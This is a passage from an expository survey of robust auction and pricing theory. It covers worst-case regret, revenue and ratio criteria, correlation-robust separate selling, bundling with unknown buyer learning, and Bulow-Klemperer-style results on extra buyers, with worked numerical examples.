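The buyer has only one value, and the two prices have their worst cases at different values, so the two worst cases cannot occur together. With n well-spaced and equally likely prices, the largest shortfall is 10/(1 + 1/n)ⁿ. This is 5 for one price, 4.44 for two and 4.22 for three, and it falls towards 10/e, or about 3.68, as n grows.

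### A compromise between the criteria

Each rule in the table performs badly on the other two criteria. Anunrojwong and colleagues call this overfitting to a criterion and look for a rule that comes as close as possible to all three optima at once. They can do this because all three criteria are versions of one problem, minimizing the maximum of λ·OPT(F) − M(F) over F. Setting λ = 1 gives regret, and λ = 0 gives guaranteed revenue. The guaranteed share is the largest λ for which the seller can keep the difference from exceeding zero.

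For a value between 1 and 10, the best compromise charges 1 with probability 0.58 and otherwise draws a price between 3.30 and 10, usually above 7.65. It guarantees revenue of 0.58 and a share of 18%, and its shortfall never exceeds 6.30. Each of these guarantees is about 58% of the best possible under its criterion. The rules in the table score 33%, 30% and 0%, each on its worst criterion.

A seller who knows a little about the distribution loses much less by compromising among the three criteria. When the seller knows the average value as well as the upper limit, Anunrojwong and colleagues found a rule that kept at least 92% under all three criteria in every case they tried. The rule that maximizes guaranteed revenue fell to as low as 58%, the ratio rule to 68% and the regret rule to 44%.

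### Two items and an upper limit

When a seller of several items knows only the most that the buyer could value each one, min-max regret is the only one of the three criteria that still determines what to charge. Max-min revenue fails because all the values may be zero, so no rule can guarantee positive revenue. Zhang (2022), in *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors*, observes that under this criterion the seller might as well keep the items. Max-min ratio fails too, because the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero as the lowest possible value does.

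Koçyiğit, Rujeerapaiboon and Kuhn, in *Robust Multidimensional Pricing* (2022), solved the case of one additive buyer and any number of items. The seller should price each item separately by the one-item rule. Her largest shortfall is then 1/e times the sum of the upper limits.

In the running example, each value is at most 1. The seller draws a price p for each item from the density 1/p between 1/e (about 0.368) and 1, for example by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and charging e^(u−1). Her expected revenue from each item then falls short of the buyer's value by at most 1/e, so the total shortfall is at most 2/e (about 0.736), however the two values are related.

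If the values are independent and uniform, a price p sells an item with probability 1 − p. Integrating p(1 − p) against the density 1/p over prices from 1/e to 1 gives expected revenue of (1 − 1/e)²/2 per item, or (1 − 1/e)² ≈ 0.400 for both. A seller who knew the prior would earn 0.549. The table compares this loss with the protection the random prices provide, measured by the shortfall from the buyer's total value.

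| Selling rule | Average revenue if values are uniform | Largest shortfall for any values |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal menu for the uniform prior | 0.549 | 1.138 |
| Bundle at 0.816 | 0.544 | 1.184 |
| Each item at 1/2 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Separate random prices | 0.400 | 0.736 |
| Random bundle price | 0.331 | 0.736 |

The optimal menu does worst against a buyer of type (1, 1), who pays 0.862 for items worth 2. Fixed prices of 1/2 are the best separate prices under the uniform prior and also the best fixed prices for regret. Koçyiğit and colleagues proved that a seller who will not randomize should charge half the upper limit of each item's value and give no bundle discount. The seller's largest shortfall is then half the sum of the limits, about 36% more than with random prices.

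The seller could also replace the random price with an equivalent menu of lotteries. A buyer who values an item at 0.8 would pay 0.432 up front for a 78% chance of getting it. Koçyiğit and colleagues expect buyers to prefer the random price, because under the lottery some of them pay without getting the item.

### The worst case lies on a line

To prove that no mechanism has a smaller maximum shortfall, Koçyiğit and colleagues find a distribution of the buyer's values under which every mechanism has an expected shortfall at least that large. In the running example, the buyer has the same value s for both items, and s is at least t with probability 1/(et) for t between 1/e and 1. If the items have different upper limits, her two values are proportional to those limits.

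Every type now lies on the diagonal of the square, so a single number s describes the buyer. Selling the two items amounts to selling one item worth 2s, so Myerson's theory applies and the best mechanism is a single price. No price earns more than 2/e on average. The buyer's total value averages 4/e, so every mechanism earns at least 2/e less than that on average.

Bundle discounts and lotteries cannot help here, because every buyer's two values have the same ratio. Zhang notes that drawing the two values independently would not give the worst case, since a bundle discount would then earn more than separate prices.

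Selling the items separately is not the only solution, because the worst case has only one dimension. Zhang shows that the seller can instead offer only the grand bundle, at a random price with density 1/p between 0.736 and 2. A buyer whose values total 1.3 then pays 1.3 − 0.736 on average, and the largest shortfall from a buyer's total value is again 0.736.

The two rules score equally on the criterion, but separate prices never earn less than the random bundle price from any type. A buyer of type (0.8, 0.5) pays 0.564 on average under either rule. A buyer of type (1, 0) pays an average of 0.632 under separate prices and 0.264 under the random bundle price, because her zero value for one item lowers her total value. The running example contains many such unbalanced types, which is why the random bundle price earns only 0.331 there.

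Random bundle prices are also optimal in *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2021), which studies a seller who does not know how much the buyer has learned about her own values. It does not immediately follow that separate random prices would do as well there, even for an additive buyer.

### Several buyers

When there are several additive buyers and the seller knows only upper limits on their values, holding a separate second-price auction with a random reserve for each item minimizes the largest shortfall. Koçyiğit, Kuhn and Rujeerapaiboon (2024) proved this in *Regret Minimization and Separation in Multi-Bidder, Multi-Item Auctions*. Zhang's paper extended a 2020 version of their result to upper limits that differ from buyer to buyer and to mechanisms that are not truthful in dominant strategies.

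If an item's upper limit is 1 for everyone, the reserve has the same distribution as the one-buyer price. Suppose the two highest values are 0.9 and 0.8. With probability 0.78 the reserve is below 0.8 and the winner pays 0.8. If the reserve is between 0.8 and 0.9, she pays the reserve, and if it is above 0.9, the item does not sell. Average revenue is 0.721, a shortfall of 0.179. If the second-highest value is below 0.368, competition has no effect on the price, and the shortfall is 0.368, as with a single buyer.

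Zhang gives each buyer her own reserve. Suppose buyer A's limit is 1 and buyer B's is 0.5. If A values the item at 0 and B values it at 0.45, a common reserve drawn between 0.368 and 1 earns 0.082 on average, while a separate reserve for B drawn between 0.184 and 0.5 earns 0.266. The largest shortfall is 0.368 under both rules, but Zhang's never does worse and sometimes does better.

Bundling no longer does as well as separate sale. In Zhang's example with three buyers and three items, each buyer values a different item at 1 and the others at 0. An auction of the grand bundle earns at most 1, which is at least 2 short of the total value of 3, while separate auctions fall short by at most 3/e, or about 1.10.

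In the worst case, each item has positive value to only one buyer, so she faces no competition for it. If she is the only buyer who values several items, her values for them rise and fall together. Values are independent across buyers, so the seller cannot use one buyer's report to learn what another would pay.

Extra buyers therefore do not reduce the largest shortfall. If their values were independent and uniform, the shortfall would vanish as their number grew, but a seller who knows only upper limits cannot rule out that all but one of them value the item at zero. For a single item, *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (2022) considers narrower classes of distributions, including one in which buyers' values tend to rise together. Second-price auctions with random reserves still minimize worst-case regret in these classes.

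Zhang suggests that these results may explain why eBay, Sotheby's and Christie's usually auction items one at a time. The explanation is partial, since the theorem requires random reserves and assumes additive buyers. The US regulator let buyers bid on packages in a 2008 sale of radio spectrum, where licences can be worth more together.

### Scale and the zero point

The criteria also respond differently to scale. If the range [1, 10] becomes [100, 1,000], the guaranteed share stays at 30%, while the largest shortfall under the regret rule rises from 3.68 to 368. Hartline argues that the ratio is therefore the right measure for rules meant for many kinds of sale. He compares it with a commission. eBay and estate agents charge a percentage, so a seller can weigh a guaranteed share against their fees.

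The guaranteed share falls as the range of values widens, from 30% when h = 10 to 18% when h = 100 and 7% when h is a million. Zhang proves that if values have no upper limit, every mechanism has infinite regret. However the seller draws her price, a buyer with a high enough value will pay only a tiny part of that value.

The regret rule therefore depends on a sensible upper limit. If the true limit for an item is 1 but the seller believes it is 2, her largest shortfall doubles from 0.368 to 0.736. If she believes it is 0.5, she never charges more than 0.5, and her largest shortfall is 0.684.

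*Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (Giannakopoulos, Poças and Tsigonias-Dimitriadis, 2019) replaces the limit with statistics. It assumes that the seller knows each item's average value and an upper limit on its standard deviation. Let r be the standard deviation divided by the average. A random price guarantees a share of roughly 1/(1 + ln(1 + r²)), and the best fixed price roughly 1/(1 + 4r²). For r = 3, these shares are about 30% and 3%. With several items, separate random prices guarantee the share for the largest r, however the values are correlated. If the seller also knows that the values are independent, a random bundle price can guarantee more, because the total value is less spread out than the individual values.

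A common objection to the ratio is that it changes when the same amount is added to the seller's revenue in every case, whereas her regret and her choice under max-min revenue do not. Suppose item one is worth between 1 and 10 to the buyer, and the seller also has an item two that the buyer certainly values at 1, which she sells for 1. If she prices item one by the ratio rule for that item alone, she is sure of 37% of the buyer's total value. If she instead draws its price p between 1.16 and 10 with density 0.464/p, she is sure of 46%. The certain income of 1 changes the best way to price item one under the ratio criterion, even though it gives no information about what the buyer would pay for that item.

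Hartline replies that zero naturally means no sale and no revenue in these problems. This is a good answer for a single sale, but it does not settle how much of the seller's other income to count. The other two criteria avoid this difficulty. Wang (2024), in *Semi-Separable Mechanisms in Multi-Item Robust Screening*, reports that selling the items separately is optimal under both criteria when the seller has some information about each item but none about their correlation.

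Anunrojwong and colleagues explain that each criterion follows from its own set of reasonable-looking axioms and that these sets contradict one another, so theory does not determine which criterion is best.

### Nature is not an adversary

The worst-case distribution in the running example puts every buyer exactly on the diagonal. A seller has little reason to expect this, since nobody chooses buyers' values to hurt her. A critic can fairly ask why she should give up revenue in likely cases to protect herself in such an unlikely one.

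Part of the answer is that the seller's guarantee holds even if no adversary is choosing the values. The separate random prices fall short by at most 0.736 for every pair of values, and by exactly that amount whenever both values are above 0.368, so she does not have to believe that she will face a particular bad case. This also fits Carroll's reading of worst-case criteria as a precise way of saying that a simple rule is dependable. The auctions are truthful in dominant strategies, so their performance also does not depend on what buyers believe about each other.

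The stronger defence is that a seller may lack the data to estimate a distribution. Zhang's example is a company selling its shares to the public for the first time. It has no past sales to indicate what investors would pay, but their budgets are often public and put an upper limit on their values. Zhang considers the approach too conservative for online advertising, where the same auction runs constantly and data are plentiful.

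In the running example, if the values really are independent and uniform, a seller who uses the regret rule earns 73% of what she could have earned with the prior. She loses this revenue even if she has a fair idea of the distribution, because the criterion gives her no way to use that knowledge. Zhang calls assuming that she knows only upper limits as extreme as assuming that she knows the whole joint distribution, and expects the truth to lie in between.

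## Known distribution for each item, unknown correlation

A shop can estimate demand for each item from its sales, but learning how a customer's values for the items are correlated is much harder. With 30 items and ten possible values for each, describing the separate distributions takes 300 numbers, and the joint distribution may take 10³⁰. Gravin and Lu, in *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*, add that buyers may hide their values to get better offers later.

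Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, studied a seller who knows the distribution of an additive buyer's value for each item but not how the values are related. She judges a menu by its expected revenue under the worst joint distribution consistent with those item distributions. Carroll proved that she maximizes this worst-case revenue by selling each item separately, at the price that would be optimal if it were the only item.

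### What each menu guarantees

Under separate prices, the buyer's payment for each item depends only on her value for that item. Average revenue therefore depends only on the distributions the seller knows. In the running example, pricing each item at 1/2 earns 0.5 on average, however the values are correlated. Other menus earn more under some joint distributions and less under others.

| Menu | Same value for both items | Independent values | Values add up to 1 | Worst case |
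|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item at 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Bundle at 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Bundle at 0.816 | 0.483 | 0.544 | 0.816 | 0.150 |
| Optimal menu for independent values | 0.490 | 0.549 | 0.786 | 0.287 |
| Random bundle price between 0.373 and 2 | 0.394 | 0.379 | 0.373 | 0.373 |

At a price p of at most 1, the bundle may earn only p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. This happens if every buyer who values item one at some v below p values item two at just under p − v, and all other buyers value both items above p. Each item's value is still uniform, but a share p of buyers have totals just below p and refuse to buy. At a price above 1, the bundle may earn nothing, because every buyer's values could add up to exactly 1.

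The pairing need not be this exact to reduce the bundle's revenue. In an example from Deb, a third of buyers value both items above 2/3, and the rest value one item below 1/3 and the other between 1/3 and 2/3, so a bundle priced at 1 earns 1/3.

A random bundle price is safer. If the seller draws it between 0.373 and 2 with density proportional to 1/p, a buyer's average payment is zero when their total value is at most 0.373 and rises linearly above that. Because this payment is convex in the total, its average across buyers is at least 0.373, which is what a buyer with the average total of 1 would pay. No random bundle price can guarantee 0.5, though. When both values are always equal, only a bundle price of 1 earns that much, and that price earns nothing when every total is just below 1.

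For menus with several offers, Gravin and Lu find the worst case by linear programming. They assign each item an amount that depends only on the buyer's value for that item, with the amounts adding up to at most her payment. The average total is the same however the values are correlated, so it is a lower bound on revenue, and the highest such bound equals the worst-case revenue. For the optimal menu, the amount is 0.431 (half the price of the pair) for each item the buyer values at 2/3 or more, and zero otherwise. The bound is then 2 × 1/3 × 0.431 = 0.287.

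If the values are independent, the seller earns 0.049 less from separate prices than from the optimal mechanism, a loss of 9%. If the values always add up to 1, separate prices earn her half of what a bundle priced at 1 would. With other distributions the loss has no limit, because a seller who knows the correlation can use lotteries to earn any multiple of the revenue from separate prices.

### A distribution that no menu can beat

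Carroll proves his theorem by constructing one joint distribution under which no mechanism earns more than separate sale. The table alone does not prove it, since a menu not in the table might earn more than 0.5 under every joint distribution.

In the running example, giving the buyer the same value for both items is enough. As in the regret problem, the seller then has in effect one item to sell, and the best price, 1, earns 1/2. When the items' distributions differ, the natural extension gives the buyer the same rank for every item, so a buyer who values item one more than 70% of buyers do also values item two more than 70% of buyers do. This works if each item's virtual value changes sign only once, from negative to positive.

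It can fail otherwise. In Carroll's counterexample, item one is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and item two is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Selling the items separately earns at most 1 + 2 = 3. If the buyer's two values always have the same rank in their distributions, the possible types are (1,2), (1,3) and (2,4). A menu of item one for 1, item two for 3 and both for 5 earns 10/3. Under this menu, the lowest and highest types get item one but the middle type does not. A truthful rule for selling item one alone could not do this.

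Carroll's general construction uses a virtual value that makes sense for any list of types. As in the earlier proofs, it starts from flows between types, where a flow from type y to type x measures how much y's temptation to pose as x costs the seller. The virtual value of type x for an item is her value for it, minus

(flow from y to x ÷ probability of x) × (y's value − x's value),

added up over every type y that is tempted to pose as x. The flows must balance. Whatever leaves a type, including what ends at the option of buying nothing, must equal her probability plus whatever arrives. As with two buyers, no mechanism can then earn more than the expected total of the positive virtual values.

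Each item in the example has its own flows. For item one, all the probability of value 2 flows to value 1. Value 1 therefore has a virtual value of 1 − (1/2 ÷ 1/2) × 1 = 0, and value 2 has a virtual value of 2. For item two, the virtual values are 0, 0 and 4.

In the joint problem, Carroll allows flows only between types that differ in one item. He divides item one's flow among the types with the same value for item one in proportion to their probabilities, and does the same for item two. Each type's virtual value for an item then equals its virtual value in the one-item problem, regardless of the type's value for the other item. Revenue is therefore at most 1 + 2 = 3, which is what separate prices earn.

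The joint probabilities must make these flows balance, which gives one linear equation for each type. Carroll proves that a solution exists by imagining a buyer whose type changes at random. At random times, either one of her values rises a level, at a rate set by that item's flows, or both values drop to their lowest levels. The probability of each pair of values is the share of time she spends there. Each value on its own moves as it would in its one-item problem, so these probabilities match the distribution the seller knows for each item. In the example, they are as follows:

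| | Item two worth 2 | Item two worth 3 | Item two worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item one worth 1 | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Item one worth 2 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 35% |

Against these types, the menu that earned 10/3 earns 2.9. If values are continuous and virtual values are always increasing, the moving type's values rise and fall together, which again gives the equal-rank distribution.

### How far the theorem reaches

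Carroll's theorem also covers a seller who offers each product in several qualities, provided that the buyer's values add up across products. For each product, she should offer the menu of qualities that would be best if she sold it alone. Carroll applies the theorem to a stylized tax problem, in which a government knows the distribution of earning ability in each year but not how one person's ability changes over time. To do as well as possible for the worst-off person in the worst case, the government should tax each year's income separately.

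Selling the items separately still gives the best revenue guarantee when the buyer has a budget that the seller knows. Gravin and Lu proved that the seller should divide the budget among the items in advance and sell each one as if the buyer had only that item's share to spend. If the buyer in the running example has 0.6, the seller should charge 0.3 for each item, which guarantees 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. At the usual prices of 1/2, a buyer who wants both items could afford only one, and revenue could be as low as 0.25. Gravin and Lu leave open what a seller should do with several buyers, or with a buyer who wants only one item.

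Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, treat Carroll's result as a case of a wider principle. A designer who has beliefs about only some of what people know can sometimes ignore the rest without loss. The paper gives conditions for this, and an example in which separation fails because the parties cannot freely transfer money.

### A little knowledge of the correlation

Knowing nothing about correlation is an extreme case, so Carroll tested what happens when the seller knows a little. He drew 1,000 random pairs of distributions for two items worth 1 to 5 each, and let the seller know that the correlation was not positive. Separate prices still gave the best guarantee in 975 cases, although textbooks usually recommend bundling when values are negatively correlated.

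As Carroll says, this is a weak test, because a correlation that is negative overall still allows many awkward joint distributions. He also considered a seller who knows that the values are negatively related within every part of their range. If the values are continuous, she should offer a discount on the pair, by much the same argument as for independent values. Carroll proved that choosing randomly between two discounts earns strictly more than pricing the items separately under every such distribution.

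### Knowledge about totals

Suppose instead that the seller knows only that the buyer's two values add up to exactly 1, as they might if the buyer has one free hour to divide between two games. Selling the bundle for 1 always earns 1. Separate prices can guarantee only 1/2, because the buyer's value for item one might be uniform on [0,1], and then no price earns more than 1/4 on average from either item.

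Che and Zhong developed a general theory for this kind of knowledge. The seller sorts her items into groups and has some information about each item's average value and about how widely each group's total value varies. Her best guarantee comes from selling each group as a bundle, at a random price drawn independently for each group. She therefore sells the items separately if each group is a single item, and sells only the grand bundle if all the items form one group.

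If the seller priced the items in a group separately, her revenue would depend on how the group's total divides among them, which she doesn't know. If she bundled across groups, it would depend on how the groups' totals are related, which she also doesn't know. The prices are random because she has only summary figures for each total. The random bundle price in the table, for example, is also optimal for a seller who knows only that the total averages 1 and never exceeds 2. If the buyer always values both items equally, and the total is at least t with probability 0.373/t for t between 0.373 and 2, every bundle price in that range earns 0.373, and no menu earns more.

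With many items, a seller who knows that the values are independent can sometimes guarantee more revenue than one who knows their exact distributions. Van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance*, assume independence but tell the seller only each item's average value μ and the average distance d of the value from μ. As the number of items grows, the best revenue guarantee approaches μ − d/2 per item, and a fixed bundle price achieves it. For values uniform on [0,1], μ is 1/2 and d is 1/4, so the guarantee is 0.375 per item. Carroll's seller, who knows that each value is uniform but not that the values are independent, can guarantee only 0.25 per item.

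The seller cannot count on the full average of 0.5, because each item might almost always be worth about 0.375 and very rarely be worth enough to contribute the remaining 0.125 of the average. The buyer then almost never has a high value for any item. If the seller knew the variance, she could rule this out, and a bundle would collect nearly the whole average.

Van Eck and colleagues also show that, among fixed bundle prices, the same price is optimal in the limit under all three worst-case criteria, which does not happen with a single item. For these figures, this price guarantees 75% of the optimum.

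### A buyer who is still learning

Someone choosing a streaming service has not seen most of its films, so she decides based on estimates of their value. In *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, Deb and Roesler assume that the seller knows the joint distribution of the buyer's true values but not what the buyer has learned about them. The seller wants a revenue guarantee that holds however the buyer learns. If the distribution is symmetric across items, selling the grand bundle at a random price gives the best guarantee.

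A bundle protects the seller because the buyer's decision depends only on her estimate of the items' total value. No other menu can guarantee more revenue, because the buyer might learn only a noisy estimate of that total. Since the items are alike, she would then estimate the same value for each, even if the true values are independent, and single-item offers and discounts would gain the seller nothing.

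Deb notes that separate random prices cannot match this guarantee when the items are independent. In the running example, the random bundle price guarantees about 0.482, while separate random prices guarantee about 0.407. The total of two independent values is less spread out than twice the value of one item, so incomplete learning can do less harm to a seller who bundles.

The same kind of uncertainty can favour the buyer. If she could choose how much to learn before the seller set the menu, she would choose a noisy estimate of her total value for the items. The seller would then offer only the bundle, at a price she would always accept. In the running example, she would gain about 0.518 on average and the seller would earn 0.482.

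### When the seller wants a guaranteed share

Under the max-min ratio, selling items separately is not optimal even if the seller has no information linking them. Wang considers a seller who knows only the range of each value. In his example, item one is worth between 1 and 100 and item two between 10 and 20. The best single-item rules under this criterion guarantee 18% of the buyer's value for item one and 59% for item two. Using both rules together guarantees only 21.6% of the buyer's total value. The worst case is a buyer who values item one at 100 and item two at 10, and pays 23.7 out of 110.

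The seller can do better by using the reliable income from item two to cover shortfalls on item one. Under Wang's optimal rule, she still draws a separate random price for each item, but each price's distribution depends on the ranges of both values. In the example, she draws item one's price between 8.15 and 100 with density 0.399/p, so she never sells it to buyers who value it at less than 8.15. She charges 10 for item two with probability 0.72 and spreads the remaining probability between 10 and 20 with the same density. Her expected revenue from item two is 3.25 more than 39.9% of the buyer's value for it, and on item one it is at most 3.25 less than that share, so she is guaranteed at least 39.9% of the buyer's total value in expectation.

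Wang calls such rules *semi-separable* and proves that no mechanism guarantees a larger share. If one item is certainly worth 1 and thirty others are each worth between 0 and 1, semi-separable rules guarantee 36%, compared with 3% for separate ratio rules. The buyer still sees one price on each item.

### Does ignorance explain separate prices?

Carroll suggests that his theorem may describe a real shopkeeper, who can estimate the demand for each item but finds thinking about joint distributions too unwieldy or unreliable. This is hard to accept literally, because the shopkeeper must know each item's distribution perfectly but know nothing about the correlation. Che and Zhong call this a "stark assumption" and say that, for a seller with exactly this knowledge, the answer may not be so surprising.

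Carroll replies that almost any assumption between full knowledge and none would be open to question, and that his is simple to state. It can also be relaxed: if the seller knows only a set of possible distributions for each item, and each set has a single worst case, she should still deal with each item separately. She also could not raise her guarantee by experimenting on early customers or asking them about each other, because the joint distribution in the proof might be the true one. Still, he prefers to treat the theorem as a benchmark. Earlier theory had no general model in which a seller does not bundle, so it gave no way to separate reasons for bundling that depend on the distribution from reasons that apply under any distribution.

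A shop that records only how many units of each item it sells is close to Carroll's case. A shop with loyalty cards can also see which items the same customers buy, which is information about correlation, and Carroll's theorem does not justify ignoring it. Deb observes that large retailers such as Walmart and Amazon mostly price items separately, while Netflix and Spotify sell everything as one bundle. Different assumptions about what the seller doesn't know can account for both practices, and Deb calls this sensitivity to assumptions "both a feature and a bug". Using it to explain the practices would require evidence of what Walmart and Netflix know about their customers.

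## One more buyer in place of a distribution

A seller who can't estimate the distribution of buyers' values may still be able to find another buyer. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) proves that, for a single item, a second-price auction with no reserve and n + 1 buyers earns at least as much on average as the optimal auction with n buyers. The seller needs to know the distribution to run the optimal auction, but not to run the second-price auction. The result assumes that the buyers' values are independent draws from one regular distribution, and that no buyer values the item at less than the seller does.

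With values uniform on [0,1], a seller earns 1/4 on average from one buyer at the best price and 1/3 from two buyers with no reserve. She earns 5/12 from two buyers with the best reserve and 1/2 from three buyers with no reserve, since 1/2 is the average of the middle of three values. With ten buyers, the best reserve adds only about 0.0001 to her revenue, while an eleventh buyer adds 0.015.

Adding a buyer does not raise revenue in every case, so a proof has to compare revenue averaged over the first buyer's value. When that value is above 1/2, a price of 1/2 earns 0.5, and the two-buyer auction earns 11/24 on average, or about 0.458. When it is below 1/2, the price earns nothing and the auction earns 5/24 on average.

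### A proof in two steps

Kirkegaard, in *A short proof of the Bulow-Klemperer auctions vs. negotiations result*, found a simple argument, which Hartline presents as follows.

1. Consider all truthful auctions for n + 1 buyers that always sell the item. Expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. With identical regular distributions, the buyer with the highest value also has the highest virtual value, so the second-price auction earns the most in this group.
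2. Run the optimal auction on the first n buyers, and if the item doesn't sell, give it to the last buyer for free. This auction is truthful, always sells, and earns exactly the optimal revenue from n buyers. The second-price auction earns at least as much.

A seller who can't recruit another buyer can also use the theorem. Hartline shows that a second-price auction with n buyers earns at least a share 1 − 1/n of the optimum for the same n buyers. This is because removing one of n buyers lowers the optimal revenue by at most 1/n, and the second-price auction with n buyers earns at least the optimum for n − 1. An auction with such a guarantee is *prior-independent*: the seller designs it without knowing the distribution, but its revenue is compared with that of the best auction for the actual distribution. With two buyers whose values are uniform, the guarantee is 50%, and the actual share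 is 80%.

Without regularity, one extra buyer may not be enough. Suppose a buyer values the item at 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and at zero otherwise. By offering one buyer a price of 1,000, the seller earns 1 on average. A second-price auction earns money only if at least two buyers have the high value, so with two buyers she earns 0.001 on average, and she needs 46 buyers to earn 1. If the high value is a million, with probability one in a million, she needs more than 1,400.

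### Holding back supply

With k identical items and buyers who want one each, Bulow and Klemperer's theorem requires k extra buyers in an auction where every winner pays the (k + 1)th highest value. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Babaioff, Feng and Luo, 2026) gives an example where k − 1 extra buyers are not enough. There are ten items and ten buyers, and each buyer values an item at v or more with probability 1/(v + 1), up to a limit of 29. A seller who knows this distribution charges 29, sells to each buyer with probability 1/30, and earns 9.67 on average. With nine extra buyers, the auction earns at most 9 on average, because selling all ten items keeps the price low.

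Babaioff and colleagues therefore let the seller hold some items back, choosing the number from the size of the market alone. In a large market with as many items as buyers, a seller who wants to guarantee 80% of the optimum under any regular distribution needs 80% more buyers if she auctions every item, but only 60% more if she auctions 80% of the items. She can't hold back more, because if every buyer valued an item at exactly 1, selling 80% of the items would earn exactly 80% of the optimum. For the same reason, holding items back does not help a seller who wants to guarantee the full optimum.

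The seller needs fewer extra buyers if the distribution has a *monotone hazard rate*, meaning that as the price rises, a buyer who is still willing to pay becomes no less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition, but distributions with long tails of rare high values do not. With a monotone hazard rate, the seller needs 34% more buyers to secure 80% of the optimum if she sells everything and 16% more if she limits supply. Matching the full optimum takes about 44% more buyers, compared with 100% under regularity alone.

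### Counting the extra buyers for several items

When the items differ, the optimal mechanism is usually unknown, so it is more useful to be able to match its revenue without finding it. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2016), in *The Competition Complexity of Auctions*, use the term *competition complexity* for the number of extra buyers a simple auction needs to earn at least as much as the optimal mechanism earns from the original buyers. For a second-price auction of one item with regularly distributed values, it is 1. Beyhaghi and Weinberg (2018), in *Optimal (and Benchmark-Optimal) Competition Complexity for Additive Buyers over Independent Items*, argue that a guarantee of 50% or even 90% of the optimal revenue may not satisfy a seller when the stakes are high.

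Eden and colleagues studied separate second-price auctions for m independent regular items and additive buyers. Their argument for one original buyer starts with an upper bound on REV. They rank each of her values within that item's distribution, so a value higher than 90% of draws has rank 0.9. REV is at most the expected sum of her virtual value for the highest-ranked item (or zero, if that is negative) and her full values for all the other items.

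In an imagined auction of item one to m buyers, the first buyer has the original buyer's rank for item one, and the others have the original buyer's ranks for the other items. If the first buyer has the highest rank, she wins when her virtual value is positive, and she contributes that virtual value. Otherwise another buyer wins and pays at least the first buyer's value. Either way, the auction earns at least what item one adds to the upper limit, and the same holds for every other item. So m buyers are enough if the seller sets the best reserves, and by Bulow and Klemperer's theorem m + 1 are enough without reserves.

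Beyhaghi and Weinberg showed that far fewer extra buyers are enough, namely n(2 + ln(1 + m/n)) for n original buyers and m items. With one original buyer, that is six extra buyers for 30 items and 16 for a million.

The number of buyers needed has to grow with m, and it can grow like the logarithm of m, just as the loss from separate prices does. The earlier seller with a million items can sell the bundle to one buyer for 7.7 million. Separate auctions with N buyers earn at most N per item, so she needs at least eight buyers to match that revenue.

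*Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) established that when there are more original buyers (n) than items (m), the number of extra buyers needed grows in proportion to √(nm). This is a small fraction of n when n is much larger than m.

### One extra buyer for the bundle

In the million-item example, a second-price auction of the grand bundle does much better, because both buyers' totals are near 7.9 million and the winner pays the lower one. Beyhaghi, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* that, for one original buyer and any number of independent regular items, such an auction with two buyers always earns at least 1/48 of REV. They asked whether the auction could match REV with some fixed number of buyers.

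Huang proved in November 2026 that two buyers are enough:

REV ≤ revenue from a two-buyer second-price auction of the bundle ≤ 2 × BREV.

The seller sets no reserve and doesn't need to know the distribution. The second inequality holds because a seller with one real buyer could draw an imaginary rival's total value from the distribution and randomly assign the real buyer to one of the two places. She would sell only the bundle and collect half the two-buyer revenue on average, so BREV is at least that much. These two inequalities imply the earlier guarantee that bundling regular items earns at least half of REV.

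Applying Bulow and Klemperer's theorem to the bundle would not prove this, because the sum of regular values need not be regular. Even when it is, the theorem compares the auction with BREV, which can be smaller than REV.

In the running example, REV from one buyer is 0.549. The table gives the average revenue from auctions without reserves.

| Buyers | Separate second-price auctions | Second-price auction of the bundle |
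|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.200 | 1.127 |

Auctioning the bundle to two buyers yields expected revenue of exactly 23/30. With two uniform items, one extra buyer is also enough for separate auctions, so the seller does not need to bundle. As the number of uniform items grows, one buyer's REV approaches 1/2 per item, and separate auctions need three buyers to match it.

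### Why two bids for the bundle are enough

Let S be a buyer's total value for all the items. Two truthful buyers make the seller collect the lower of two independent draws of S. On average, this is the average of S minus G(S), where G is half the average gap between two draws. If F(t) is the probability that S is at most t, then G(S) is the integral of F(t)(1 − F(t)). In the running example, S averages 1 and G(S) is

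2 × ∫ (t²/2)(1 − t²/2) dt = 7/30,

with the integral running from 0 to 1 and the factor of 2 covering totals above 1. The auction therefore earns 1 − 7/30 = 23/30.

Huang has to show that every menu for one buyer also leaves at least G(S) uncollected. As in the entropy proof, S is the buyer's payment p plus her gain u plus the value ℓ of whatever she doesn't get. Huang works with w = S − u = p + ℓ. The gain has to be subtracted first because unsold value can't account for all the variation in S. For example, if every type buys the bundle of all the items at a fixed price, nothing is left unsold, but S can still vary.

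1. Suppose the buyer's value for one item rises by a small δ, and her current offer gives her that item with probability x. She could keep the offer and gain δx, so w rises by at most δ(1 − x). If she is certain to get the item, w doesn't rise at all.
2. Hold her other values fixed, and let F and f now be the distribution and density of this item's value s. The variation that this item causes in w is the integral of F(s)(1 − F(s)) times the rate at which w rises. For a regular item, F(s)(1 − F(s)) ≤ s·f(s). The variation is therefore at most the average of s(1 − x), which is the value of this item that goes unsold.
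3. Change one type into another, independent type by replacing one value at a time. Because the values are independent, every list along the way has the same distribution as the first. The gap between the two ends is at most the sum of the gaps at each step, so G(w) is at most the average of ℓ.
4. Average revenue is the average of w minus the average of ℓ, which is at most the average of w minus G(w). That is the average of the lower of two draws of w. Since w never exceeds S, this is at most the average of the lower of two draws of S, which is what the auction earns.

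Only step 2 uses regularity. Regularity makes the revenue curve concave, so the curve never rises above any of its tangents. The tangent at price s has height s − F(s)(1 − F(s))/f(s) at the point where the seller always sells. This height can't be negative, because the revenue at that point isn't negative.

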